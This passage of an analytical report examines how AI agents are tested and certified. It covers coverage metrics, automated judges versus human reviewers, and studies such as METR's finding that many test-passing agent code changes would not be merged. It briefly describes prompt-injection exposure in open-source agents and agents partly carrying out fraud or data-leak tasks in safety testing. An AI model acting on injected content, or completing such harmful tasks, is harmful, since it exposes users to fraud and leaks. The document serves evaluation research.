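Evidence on change over time comes from British general practice. In 2004 the National Health Service began paying family doctors for meeting targets on selected kinds of care. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) followed 23 rewarded and 19 unrewarded activities in 148 English practices. In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities improved faster than they had before, while the unrewarded ones overall kept to their earlier trend. By the third year, the unrewarded activities had fallen below the level predicted from that trend. This shortfall is closer to the model's result, but it depends on how long the earlier improvement would have lasted.

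The neglected part was not especially hard to measure in either case. IIHS only needed to move the barrier to the other side, and Doran and colleagues could measure unrewarded care from patient records. Both cases suggest that effort follows rewards, but they leave open whether it also follows ease of measurement. For AI agents, ease of measurement would affect effort through rewards only if it determined which results buyers and certifiers reward. The crash-test case also shows how fast rewards can change. Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* reports that, from the 2018 model year, a car needed a good or acceptable passenger-side result to win IIHS's top award.

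### What open-source developers test

Open-source projects publish their test files, so researchers can count what developers test. The studies that have done this for AI agents did not examine pay or certificates. They can show what developers test, but not whether developers chose those tests because of a reward. Their evidence therefore bears on the first of the three propositions about certificates, which concerns where testing effort goes.

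*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled 377 test functions from 39 frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, and 382 from 439 applications, and recorded which component each one tested. Tools and similar resources, such as databases and programs that convert data, made up 30% of the tests in frameworks and 39% in applications. The language model made up about 5% in both, and prompts, the written instructions to the model, about 1%. The shares for tools and models were nearly the same when measured by lines of test code. In older machine-learning software, testing the model typically takes 24–30% of the effort.

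Hasan and colleagues attribute the pattern to tools being easier to control and observe than a model whose answers vary. Many developers replace the model with a stand-in that gives fixed replies, which makes the tests repeatable but leaves the model itself untested. Tools for automated judging exist, but only 1.1% of the tests in applications used the one the study tracked. Price may be part of the reason, since Hasan and colleagues cite a cost of almost $79 per 1,000 gradings with a top reasoning model.

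These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't ask developers for their reasons, and there is a more innocent one. Most teams that build agents use a model from another company, which runs its own tests on it, so they may sensibly focus on testing the parts they wrote themselves. This doesn't explain the 1% for prompts, which the teams did write. A change in the model can break a working prompt, and without regression tests (tests repeated after each change), the team may not notice.

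In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied the software that surrounds a model, passing on its requests, running its tools and keeping its memory. In ten widely used open-source agents, they traced which code depends on the model's output, such as a line that selects a tool based on the model's answer. This code made up 22% of the lines on average. Existing tests ran 44% of those lines and 41% of their branches, which are the paths a program can take at a decision point.

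To see whether the tests would catch mistakes, Xiong and colleagues inserted small artificial faults into this code. The tests caught only 34% of them on average, ranging from 4% to 71% across agents. Many of the missed faults were in code that no test ran. In about a quarter of all cases, a test ran the faulty code and still passed because the error didn't reach anything the test checked. Voas described this same problem in ordinary programs.

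The code that depends on the model was tested about as thoroughly as the whole codebase, so these figures don't show that developers avoid testing it. Tests ran 49% of all lines and only 37% of all branches, and by the branch measure the model-dependent code was slightly better tested than the rest. The differences are clearer within that code. Xiong and colleagues classified 700 of its decision points by purpose and found that the tests had tried every outcome for 38% of the decisions about tool actions, but for only 18% of those about recovering from errors and 14% of those about coordinating the agent's steps. A tool action has a declared format, so a developer can list valid and invalid examples. Testing how an agent recovers from an error in its ninth step is harder because the developer has to recreate the first eight.

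This fits the suspicion that developers test what is easy to control, although severity could produce a similar ranking, because an agent does damage through its tool actions. Two further results support ease as the explanation. Tests of one agent, Kimi Code, ran 93% of its model-dependent lines. Its developers had built reusable imitation models and servers, which made the awkward situations easy to recreate. Xiong and colleagues then wrote a program that generates such tests, and it found 122 bugs in the ten agents, 88 of them new. The developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared. So the neglected code did contain faults that better tools could find, though the number of bugs doesn't show how much harm they could have done.

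A result in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the suspicion. Dai and colleagues reviewed 157 open-source agents and found ordinary software tests in 87% of them and security or safety tests in 61%. Only eight projects (5%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. In 45 projects, they found a way for untrusted content, such as a web page, to influence a later action, so at least 37 of those 45 had no such test in their files.

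Prompt injection is a severe risk and fairly easy to stage, so tests for it would be common if either severity or ease alone decided what gets tested. One possible reason they aren't is that an agent's resistance is hard to judge, because the model may resist nine times and give in the tenth. The security tests that Dai and colleagues did find often check a fixed rule, for instance that a browser agent can't open a forbidden site, and a single run is enough to check that. Developers may also test for injection privately, or rely on safeguards instead. Among the 45 projects with an exposed path, 39 had some form of approval or authorization for sensitive actions, though the presence of such a control in the code doesn't show whether it works.

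### Where people do the checking

Companies that run agents for customers or staff test them differently. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 31 respondents who had a deployed system and described their evaluation methods, 74% used human reviewers, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules, with some naming more than one method. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparing versions with live users.

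The reasons they gave have little to do with rewards. Teams in regulated fields had no public data to build tests from, and one team adapted its agent so much for each client that a common test made no sense. Mistakes by an agent that prepares insurance approvals may come to light only when a patient's treatment is delayed or somebody loses money. Customer support and human-resources work needed judgement that couldn't be reduced to rules. Many of these teams paid people to check the qualities that were hard to test automatically, which is the opposite of what the suspicion predicts.

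van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, reached a similar view from interviews with 19 practitioners who build products on language models, not all of them agents. They argue that informal checks, in which someone tries the product and forms an impression, are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models and should not be dismissed as bad practice. They also cite an earlier study of Microsoft teams by Nahar and colleagues, in which manual testing took up 76.6% of the effort.

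The open-source studies counted tests and lines of code, not effort. At the prices assumed earlier, a team that split its money equally between automated and human testing would still record 300 automated runs for every human one. The first proposition, that testing effort goes to risks that are cheap to test, therefore has fair support for automated tests in open-source projects but much less for how staff spend their time at companies that have deployed agents.

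Human review has blind spots too. Reviewers mostly see normal work, so someone who reads a hundred refund conversations may never see one from a fraudster. Pan and colleagues' interviewees put the quality and correctness of results ahead of security, which they expected limits on the agent, such as read-only access to records, to handle. The results of human checks can also be hard to act on. Some of van der Maden and colleagues' practitioners collected plenty of results but didn't know what to fix, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the model or the step that looks up information.

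Ease of measurement may also influence which agents companies build. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80% of respondents with deployed agents said that increasing productivity was a reason for building them, and 12% said that reducing risk was. Time saved is easy to measure, but a reduction in risk takes long observation to show. Pan and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the difference, but companies may also want productivity more.

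### Which risks developers put first

Developers' accounts give some idea of how they choose what to test. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agents at IBM and asked them to rank five risks to their product. Ten described trouble assessing risks at all, because they lacked agreed right answers, had too few realistic examples, or doubted that general benchmarks applied to their case. One developer of a legal and compliance agent saw "almost no way to say that this is correct, this is incorrect".

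When the developers explained their rankings, they talked mainly about consequences for the product. Fourteen mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether users would adopt it, 12 failures in live use and 11 legal compliance. Harms further from the product, such as lost jobs, got less attention. The developers seem to have ranked risks more by severity than by ease of testing, if severity means damage to the business. Buyers and lawmakers also have a good deal of influence, since a risk moves up the list when a client asks about it or a law penalizes it.

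Lee and colleagues go further and report that developers gave priority to risks that were harder to measure and mitigate, which would contradict the suspicion that testing effort goes to what is easy to measure. The interviews support the claim about mitigation better than the claim about measurement. Nine developers considered how hard a risk would be to fix, and some ranked a risk higher because nobody yet knew how to prevent it. But a risk that is hard to prevent may still be easy to test for. For example, a company can easily show that its agent leaks data and still have no reliable way to stop the leaks.

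Developers don't always work on the risks they rank highly, either. Twenty-two of the 35 developers described the engineering effort that safeguards require as an obstacle, and nine mentioned time pressure. One developer ranked leaks of confidential company data near the top because no one fully understood how to prevent them, but said the team had too few engineers and had "prioritized other functionalities first".

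## What test counts and coverage figures show

The studies of open-source agents measured testing by counting tests and the lines of code they run. Certificates for agents also come with test counts, but a count alone has no denominator. For example, 2,000 test conversations could be 2,000 different situations or 20 situations reworded a hundred times each. Coverage adds a denominator by measuring the share of a defined set, such as lines of code or risk categories, that the tests exercised. Software engineers have long disagreed about how much a coverage figure indicates about the faults that tests would catch, and their evidence helps in judging the figures that people now quote for agents.

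### Three measures of the same code

Suppose the retailer's rule is that the agent may pay refunds of up to $200 if the customer has a receipt or a manager approves. A programmer enforces the rule with a short function outside the model:

```
def may_refund(amount, has_receipt, manager_ok):
    approved = False
    if amount < 200 and (has_receipt or manager_ok):
        approved = True
    return approved
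```

| Test | Amount | Receipt | Manager approves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | yes | no | approved |
| 2 | $300 | yes | no | refused |
| 3 | $100 | no | no | refused |
| 4 | $100 | no | yes | approved |

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Test 1 runs every line, so it alone gives 100%. Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, counts both outcomes of each decision, so full coverage also needs test 2. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires, for each of the three conditions in the "if" line, two tests showing that changing that condition alone changes the decision. Tests 1 and 2 do this for the amount, tests 1 and 3 for the receipt, and tests 3 and 4 for the manager. Four tests therefore give full MC/DC, although the conditions have eight combinations.

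All four tests run a faulty line, but none detects the fault. The programmer wrote "less than 200" where the rule allows up to $200, so the function refuses a valid refund of exactly $200. The function also doesn't check whether the customer has already had a refund on the same order. The missing check wouldn't lower any coverage figure, because coverage measures only code that has been written.

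Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) showed in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* that tests often run code without really checking it. In 14 open-source Java projects, they emptied functions that the tests had run, one at a time, and reran the tests. In projects with tests of single components, no test failed for an average of 11% of the functions. In projects with tests of whole systems, the average was 35%, and in one project the figure was 71%. The researchers concluded that coverage is a valid indicator of effectiveness for component tests but not for system tests. A test conversation with the refund agent exercises the whole system, so coverage figures from such conversations warrant extra caution.

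### Whether higher coverage means catching more faults

Researchers usually study this question by inserting small artificial faults into a program and counting how many the tests catch, as Xiong and colleagues did for agents. They call each altered copy of the program a mutant. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) used this method on five Java systems of up to 724,000 lines in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They assembled 31,000 test suites of 3 to 3,000 tests each by drawing at random from the developers' tests.

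Suites with higher coverage caught more mutants, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. But a suite of 1,000 tests will usually cover more code and catch more faults than a suite of ten, so the number of tests could explain the link. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation was typically low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still informative. Stricter kinds of coverage were no better than statement coverage at predicting how many mutants a suite caught.

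Other studies found stronger links. *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) compared more than 200 Java projects. Statement coverage had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of mutants caught by the projects' existing tests, and 0.54 when a tool had generated the tests. *Code Coverage and Test Suite Effectiveness* (Kochhar, Thung and Lo, 2015) used real bugs and found a moderate correlation in one system and a strong one in another. *Impact of Coverage on Bug Density* (2017) analysed 16,000 bug reports and fixes for a large database product at SAP and found that code covered by tests had fewer later bugs for its size.

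The results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Gopinath and colleagues asked whether projects with high coverage tend to have good tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes asked whether, when two test suites for the same project are the same size, the one with higher coverage is better. The first can be true even if the second is not, because developers who care about testing may write tests that both reach more code and check it more carefully. Their projects would then have high coverage and good tests, without the coverage being what makes the tests good.

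The two groups also treated the number of tests differently. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), written by a team that included Holmes and other researchers from both 2014 studies, argues that comparing random suites of a fixed size is misleading. Developers don't set out to write exactly 100 tests. Because coverage and size rise together, holding size fixed removes much of the variation in coverage, which necessarily weakens the correlation. The paper also points out that a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a suite caught one particular bug, can't reach 1; its maximum is about 0.8 if half the suites catch the bug and 0.58 if a tenth of them do. This limit matters less for the 2014 result, which used the share of many mutants caught.

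Chen and colleagues then made a more realistic comparison on 231 real faults. They built test suites by adding one test at a time, keeping it only if it covered something new. These suites caught more faults than random suites of the same size. Coverage therefore helps a developer choose the next test until the suite has covered everything, which happens early. Suites that Chen and colleagues built to catch every mutant were larger and caught more of the real faults.

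### Tests that language models write

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the 2014 analysis for tests written by language models. Eleven models, two of them in two configurations, wrote about 100,000 tests for 318 Java functions that had each once contained a real bug. Configurations whose tests had higher average branch coverage tended to catch more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, and the correlation was the same when every suite had ten tests. But among suites from a single model, the correlations were typically below 0.2.

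So coverage was a fairly good guide to which model wrote better tests, but a poor one for comparing suites from the same model. The comparison across models has only 13 data points, one per configuration, although the branch coverage result is statistically strong. If the same pattern holds for agents, a buyer could learn something by comparing the coverage that two testing firms achieve, but would learn much less from a vendor raising its own coverage from 70% to 90% with the same test generator.

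Those results come from tests that the models wrote after being given a correct version of the code. When the models were given the buggy version, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection, both across models and within them. In one example, a function should have treated two pieces of text as equal if they had the same characters, but a bug made it reject some matches. A model given the buggy code wrote a test that required the wrong answer. Such a test passes as long as the bug remains, and it still counts towards coverage. If a vendor has a model write tests from the refund function above, one of them could require the function to refuse $200.

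### Coverage as a check on requirements

Avionics engineers avoid this problem by writing tests from the requirements and measuring coverage afterwards. DO-178B, a standard that US aviation regulators accept for airborne software, requires full MC/DC for the most critical programs, as does its successor, DO-178C. If the requirements-based tests leave some code uncovered, the engineers must find out why. They may have missed a test, the requirements may be incomplete, or the code may serve no purpose. For the refund function, a gap in the coverage of the manager's approval might reveal that nobody wrote down when managers may approve refunds.

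Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the MC/DC rule may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their evidence is limited, because they combined tests at random and their suites rarely reached very high coverage. Avionics engineers must also explain every gap in coverage, and the explanations may be more useful than the final percentage. Zhao and colleagues found that modified condition coverage, a close relative of MC/DC, sometimes correlated only weakly with simpler measures, so stricter measures can add information in their setting.

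A coverage percentage means less if someone chose the tests to reach it. Chen and colleagues took suites that had caught a fault and kept only enough tests to preserve full coverage. Many of the smaller suites were substantially less likely to catch the fault, despite having the same coverage. Gopinath and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random tests of 14 program components soon stopped adding branch coverage but went on finding faults. A tester who stopped when coverage stopped rising would have missed those faults, and a vendor has a reason to stop there if buyers reward a coverage figure.

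The first coverage measures for AI counted parts of the model, much as software coverage counts lines of code. From 2017, researchers measured neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's units that test inputs activate. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) examined five such measures on nine combinations of models and data. Among test sets of the same size, those with a larger share of inputs that exposed errors generally did not have higher coverage. In one trial, adding 5,000 ordinary images raised coverage slightly more than adding 5,000 images designed to fool the network. A measure of how much an input differed from the training data did better on more than half of the combinations.

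### Choosing the denominator for an agent

The retailer that uses the refund agent might list ten categories of risk, such as unauthorized payments and leaked data. Requests reach the agent through four interfaces (text, screen, phone and email workflow), so there are 40 combinations of category and interface, or cells. If a vendor runs 2,000 text scenarios, 200 in each category, it tests all ten categories but only 10 of the 40 cells.

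| What the vendor counts | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Requests, if 19 in 20 arrive as text | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Interfaces | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Cells | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Cells in three languages, if all tests are in English | 10 of 120 | 8% |

All five figures are correct and describe the same tests. Changing the scope also changes the figures. If the vendor leaves the phone line out of the certificate, the tests cover 10 of 30 cells, and coverage rises from 25% to 33% without another test. There can be good reasons to remove a cell. For example, an agent can't mishear a typed amount. But removing a cell because it is expensive to test raises coverage in the same way.

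The vendor could also reach 100% cell coverage by adding one scenario to each of the 30 empty cells. These runs would reveal very little, because a single run has a 95% chance of catching a failure only if the failure occurs at least 95% of the time. Spreading 2,000 scenarios evenly would put 50 in each cell, enough for a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in about 6% of runs. With 200 scenarios in each text cell, the vendor has the same chance of catching a failure that occurs in 1.5% of runs, but it learns nothing about the other interfaces. A coverage figure for an agent therefore needs a minimum number of runs per cell, and a vendor may reasonably concentrate its tests on text if nearly all requests arrive that way.

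Vendors also have a financial reason to prefer the first row of the table. At the prices assumed earlier, 50 runs in each of the ten text cells cost $25, while the same number of phone calls with human callers costs $7,500. If a buyer asks only for category coverage, the vendor has no reason to pay for the calls.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes five coverage measures for agents, which concern the tools an agent uses, the decision paths it takes, the states it reaches, the boundary cases it meets and the models it runs on. The retailer can list its refund agent's tools, so tool coverage has a clear denominator. State coverage is harder to calculate because, according to Bhardwaj, an agent that handles natural language has an effectively infinite state space. Someone has to group the states before computing a percentage, and broader groups give higher figures. None of the five measures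 counts interfaces as such, so text scenarios alone could achieve full tool coverage for the refund agent.

Bhardwaj can calculate coverage from recordings of past runs at no extra cost. The framework also includes a counterpart to mutants, in which a tester makes small changes to an agent's prompt, tools, model or context and checks whether the tests detect them. This addresses the main weakness of coverage more directly. Bhardwaj's trials, 7,605 runs across three scenarios and five models, mainly measure the cost of detecting that an agent has got worse. They don't settle whether agents with higher coverage on the five measures have fewer undetected failures. The experience with neuron coverage and Xiong and colleagues' finding that agents' tests often ran faulty code and still passed are both reasons to test this before certifiers rely on the figures.

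### Checks that never ran

A report can even count tests that did not take place. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic check that had to pass before a new version of some software, which detects conditions in sensor data, could be released. In one run the check passed after 48 seconds, although it had run neither of its two false-alarm tests and only six of its eight consistency tests. A database hadn't been set up, so the affected tests returned errors and the program left them out of the results. It then checked the remaining results for violations, found none and reported a pass. This went on for about two weeks.

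The repaired check compares the number of tests that ran with the number expected from the test definitions. It also has a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. After the repair, the check failed on six of the eight consistency tests, the same six that it had been passing. Jeon advises testing any such check with an input on which every test fails to run, because a rule that only counts violations will pass that input.

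The system was a single sensor-data pipeline, not an AI agent, and Jeon doesn't estimate how common the problem is. But a test harness for the refund agent could easily have the same problem. If a tester schedules 500 simulated phone calls and only 120 connect, a report of "no unauthorized refunds" would be true even though 380 of the tests never took place. Connections are more likely to fail on the phone and in email workflows than in text, because more equipment and software has to work, so the gaps would be largest on the interfaces that are already hard to test. An auditor can check for this by asking how many scenarios the tester planned, how many ran to the end and how many produced a verdict.

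A test can also finish without a clear result, and Bhardwaj proposes the verdict "inconclusive" for an agent with too few runs to separate a real change from chance. A report that offers only "pass" and "fail" cannot record an inconclusive test or a test that never ran, which are different problems.

### What low coverage reveals

Coverage figures are most useful when they are low. Tests can't detect a fault in code they never run, so an uncovered line is a definite gap in the test evidence. Even a line that tests do run may not have been checked properly. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find the under-tested parts of a program. The same reasoning applies to cells. If the refund agent's certificate shows no phone tests, its buyer knows that any assurance about phone calls must come from documents or another source.

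Coverage figures for separate parts of a system can reveal neglect that an overall figure would hide. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha and colleagues, 2021) examined 27 long-established Java libraries and found that tests covered much of the error-handling code less well than the code overall. Xiong and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents, where tests tried few of the decisions about recovering from errors. The Java tests still caught 68% of the 12,331 faults that Lima and colleagues inserted into the error-handling code, so low coverage showed where to look but did not measure how many faults the tests would miss.

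Gaps in test coverage can also show what developers avoid testing. In *Testability First!*, Ghafari, Eggiman and Nierstrasz (2019) studied 200 bugs in a Swiss logistics company's software for sending and receiving mail. The bugs affected 244 components, of which only eight had automated unit tests. Existing tests at least partly covered the faulty component for three of the 140 bugs the researchers considered hard to test for (2%) and seven of the 16 they did not (44%), though developers had written some of the tests for the seven only while fixing the bug.

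In interviews, developers said they tended to give up on a test when it looked like too much work and seldom considered how serious a bug was when deciding whether to write one. This supports the first proposition, that effort goes to what is easy to test, and suggests that severity does not explain where effort goes. But the evidence comes from one company, and the researchers made their own judgements of what was hard to test. The developers also blamed changing requirements and pressure to add features. Managers later set a coverage target, and tests written after that were better at catching artificial faults, which suggests that testing improved in this case.

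## How automated grading compares with human judgement

A coverage figure shows which situations the tests reached, but testers still need an oracle to determine whether the agent behaved properly in them. For agents, they mostly use end-state checks, automated judges (language models used as graders) and human reviewers. An end-state check is a program that inspects only the final state of the environment, such as the retailer's payment records. Human reviewers may be trained annotators, experts in the work or ordinary users.

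### What each oracle can see

The table applies the three oracles to possible failures of the refund agent.

| Failure | End-state check | Automated judge with a transcript | Human reviewer with recordings and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $150 into the wrong account | Catches it if the tester programmed the right account | Can catch it if the transcript shows both accounts | Can catch it, but may overlook one digit |
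| Opens a stranger's record, then pays correctly | Misses it | Can catch it if the transcript lists tool calls | Can catch it from the same list |
| Quotes a refund policy that doesn't exist | Misses it | Can catch it if the tester supplies the real policy | Can catch it if familiar with the policy |
| Sounds impatient on the phone | Misses it | Misses it, because the transcript is text | Can hear it |

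End-state checks are exact, but they cover only what someone thought to program. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), warns of new risks if testers check only an agent's final answer and not how it got there. An automated judge can assess the whole run, but only from what the test harness recorded. People can use the most kinds of evidence, but they are slow. Microsoft, which offers automated evaluators to its customers, describes human evaluation as costly and hard to scale, and says that continuous checking by people would be nearly impossible.

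### Code that passes its tests

Software projects are a good place to compare automated grading with human judgement because they have both programmed tests and maintainers, the developers who decide whether to accept ("merge") a change. In *Research Update* (2025), the research group METR had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's changes passed the maintainers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 changes by hand and found none ready to merge.

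Eleven of the 15 changes had also failed the tests, so only the other four show what the tests missed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change ready to merge.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software issues on which programmed tests grade the agent's solution. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted years before, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers' acceptance rate for the AI-written changes was still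 24 percentage points below those changes' test pass rate. About half of the passing changes would not have been merged.

Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't solve the problem, which a buyer would care about as much as a maintainer. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which matters less to someone asking whether the software is safe. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise a change after review. METR used models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

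Programmed tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, and such tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR had maintainers review solutions to 27 issues that the tests had rejected, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue. The tests in METR's sample therefore erred mostly by being too lenient.

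Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, designed the FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the benchmark grades a change with hidden tests and a list of criteria written by a maintainer. These cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else and whether it follows the project's conventions.

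This approach still needs human judgement, but mostly before the test. Preparing 100 tasks at 40 hours each takes 4,000 hours of expert work. Cognition can then grade each additional agent with little extra work. A certifier could do the same for refund agents by paying experienced clerks to write the criteria once. The grading would miss any kind of mistake the clerks hadn't thought of.

### Judging conduct in nine languages

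A program that decides whether an agent behaved safely is harder to write than one that decides whether code works, so testers often use an automated judge. In 2025, government institutes from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada compared two such judges with people. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that two agents each attempted 156 tasks in English and versions of them in eight other languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information and used simulated tools. Human annotators and both judges then read the agents' trajectories and marked each run pass or fail.

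The larger judge disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of runs, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives averages of about 23% and 28%, respectively. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The smaller judge's developer had claimed support only for English.

Some disagreements were clear errors by the automated judges. They classified one task as harmless even though it required the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. In another case, a judge recorded an "outright refusal" even though it had noted that the agent started the harmful task. Other disagreements were about what counts as a failure. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, annotators failed it for carrying out part of the task, while some judges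 passed it because it hadn't finished. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

Judge errors can also make comparisons between agents unreliable. South Korea's institute ran a variation of the test on models of different sizes, and one large model did worse on fraud than a smaller model from the same family. The institute could not tell whether the larger model had behaved worse or the judges had mislabelled some runs.

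A disagreement rate from this exercise is a poor guide to how the same judge would perform in certification. The annotators marked roughly two-thirds of the runs as failures, and a certified agent should fail far less often. Suppose the refund agent fails in 4% of runs. A judge that passed every run would agree with human reviewers 96% of the time while catching no failures. So a vendor's statement that its judge "agrees with experts in 96% of cases" could describe a good judge or a useless one. A buyer needs to know both the judge's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and its specificity (the share of sound runs it passes).

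### Scripted prompts, attackers and ordinary users

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme varied how testers produced the conversations. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) provides for three levels of testing. In model testing, testers use a fixed script of prompts to confirm what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules, and in field testing, people use it as they would in ordinary life. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organizations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, plan meals and plan trips. The plot spoilers stood in for confidential information that would have been too risky to use.

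Human annotators labelled conversations from all three levels, so differences between the levels don't come from switching between human and automated graders. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television assistant | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
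| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scripted prompts made the trip planner and the television assistant look safer than the other tests did, and the meal planner look riskier. A certifier that relied on the script alone could not have known whether it was overstating or understating the risk. However, *Branching Out* (2025), which explains the scoring method, cautions that the pilot results do not yet account for measurement uncertainty, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The scores also can't be compared between applications.

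In field testing, ordinary users and trained annotators rated the same applications differently. The television assistant's risk score was 5.00 based on users' questionnaires and 3.58 from the annotators. For the other two applications, the users' scores were lower than the annotators'. Neither group is right about everything. For example, a customer of the refund agent knows whether a conversation was frustrating, but may be satisfied with an answer because they don't realise that the policy it describes doesn't exist.

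ARIA shows that a public body can organize tests that use human attackers and ordinary users as well as scripts. The pilot's rules required every application to converse in text, so it doesn't show how well this approach works for agents that speak or operate screens.

### Where human graders go wrong

Human reviewers are often the standard for checking automated judges, but they also make mistakes and disagree with each other. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. Annotators in the ARIA pilot answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 964 assessments of whether an application had broken its rules. Annotators in the joint exercise disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some marked nearly every run as a pass or a fail, while others more readily set difficult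 runs aside.

Experts also disagree when they judge research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two trials in which the AI conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore had better-informed reviewers grade the work of AI agents. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although the agents had managed all the engineering without human help. The reviewers objected to the choice of data and experiments, and to conclusions that didn't follow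 from the evidence. A program that checked whether the experiments ran and the results could be reproduced would have missed these faults.

Automated reviewers also assessed the agents' drafts. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, but the agents' own reviewing model never recommended acceptance. The reviewing model raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but it listed the fatal ones among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Both papers deserved rejection, so a model that rejected everything would have given the same recommendations, and the experiment can't show whether the reviewing model recognizes good work.

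The human grades also have weaknesses. The researchers who graded the papers knew an AI had written them, and had already chosen their own way of answering the questions. In-depth reviews take days, which limited the study to two papers. An agent's certifier has the same problem on a larger scale. Someone who reads 3,000 refund conversations to find three failures will get tired and may miss one.

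### Correcting a reported failure rate

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can estimate the true failure rate from the one it reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. The judge's flags consist of the real failures that it catches and its false alarms on sound runs:

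observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 50 of the refund agent's 1,000 test runs as failures, and its specificity is 98%, meaning it wrongly flags 2% of successful runs. A certificate would show a 5% failure rate whatever the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it catches. If its sensitivity is 80%, the true failure rate is 0.03 / 0.78, or 3.8%. The judge caught about 31 of 38 failures and raised about 19 false alarms. If its sensitivity is only 30%, the true rate is 0.03 / 0.28, or 10.7%. The judge then caught about 32 of 107 failures, raised about 18 false alarms and passed about 75 runs in which the agent had failed.

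| True failure rate if the judge reports 5% | Specificity 97% | Specificity 98% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Sensitivity 50% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 8.2% |
| Sensitivity 30% | 7.4% | 10.7% | 13.8% |

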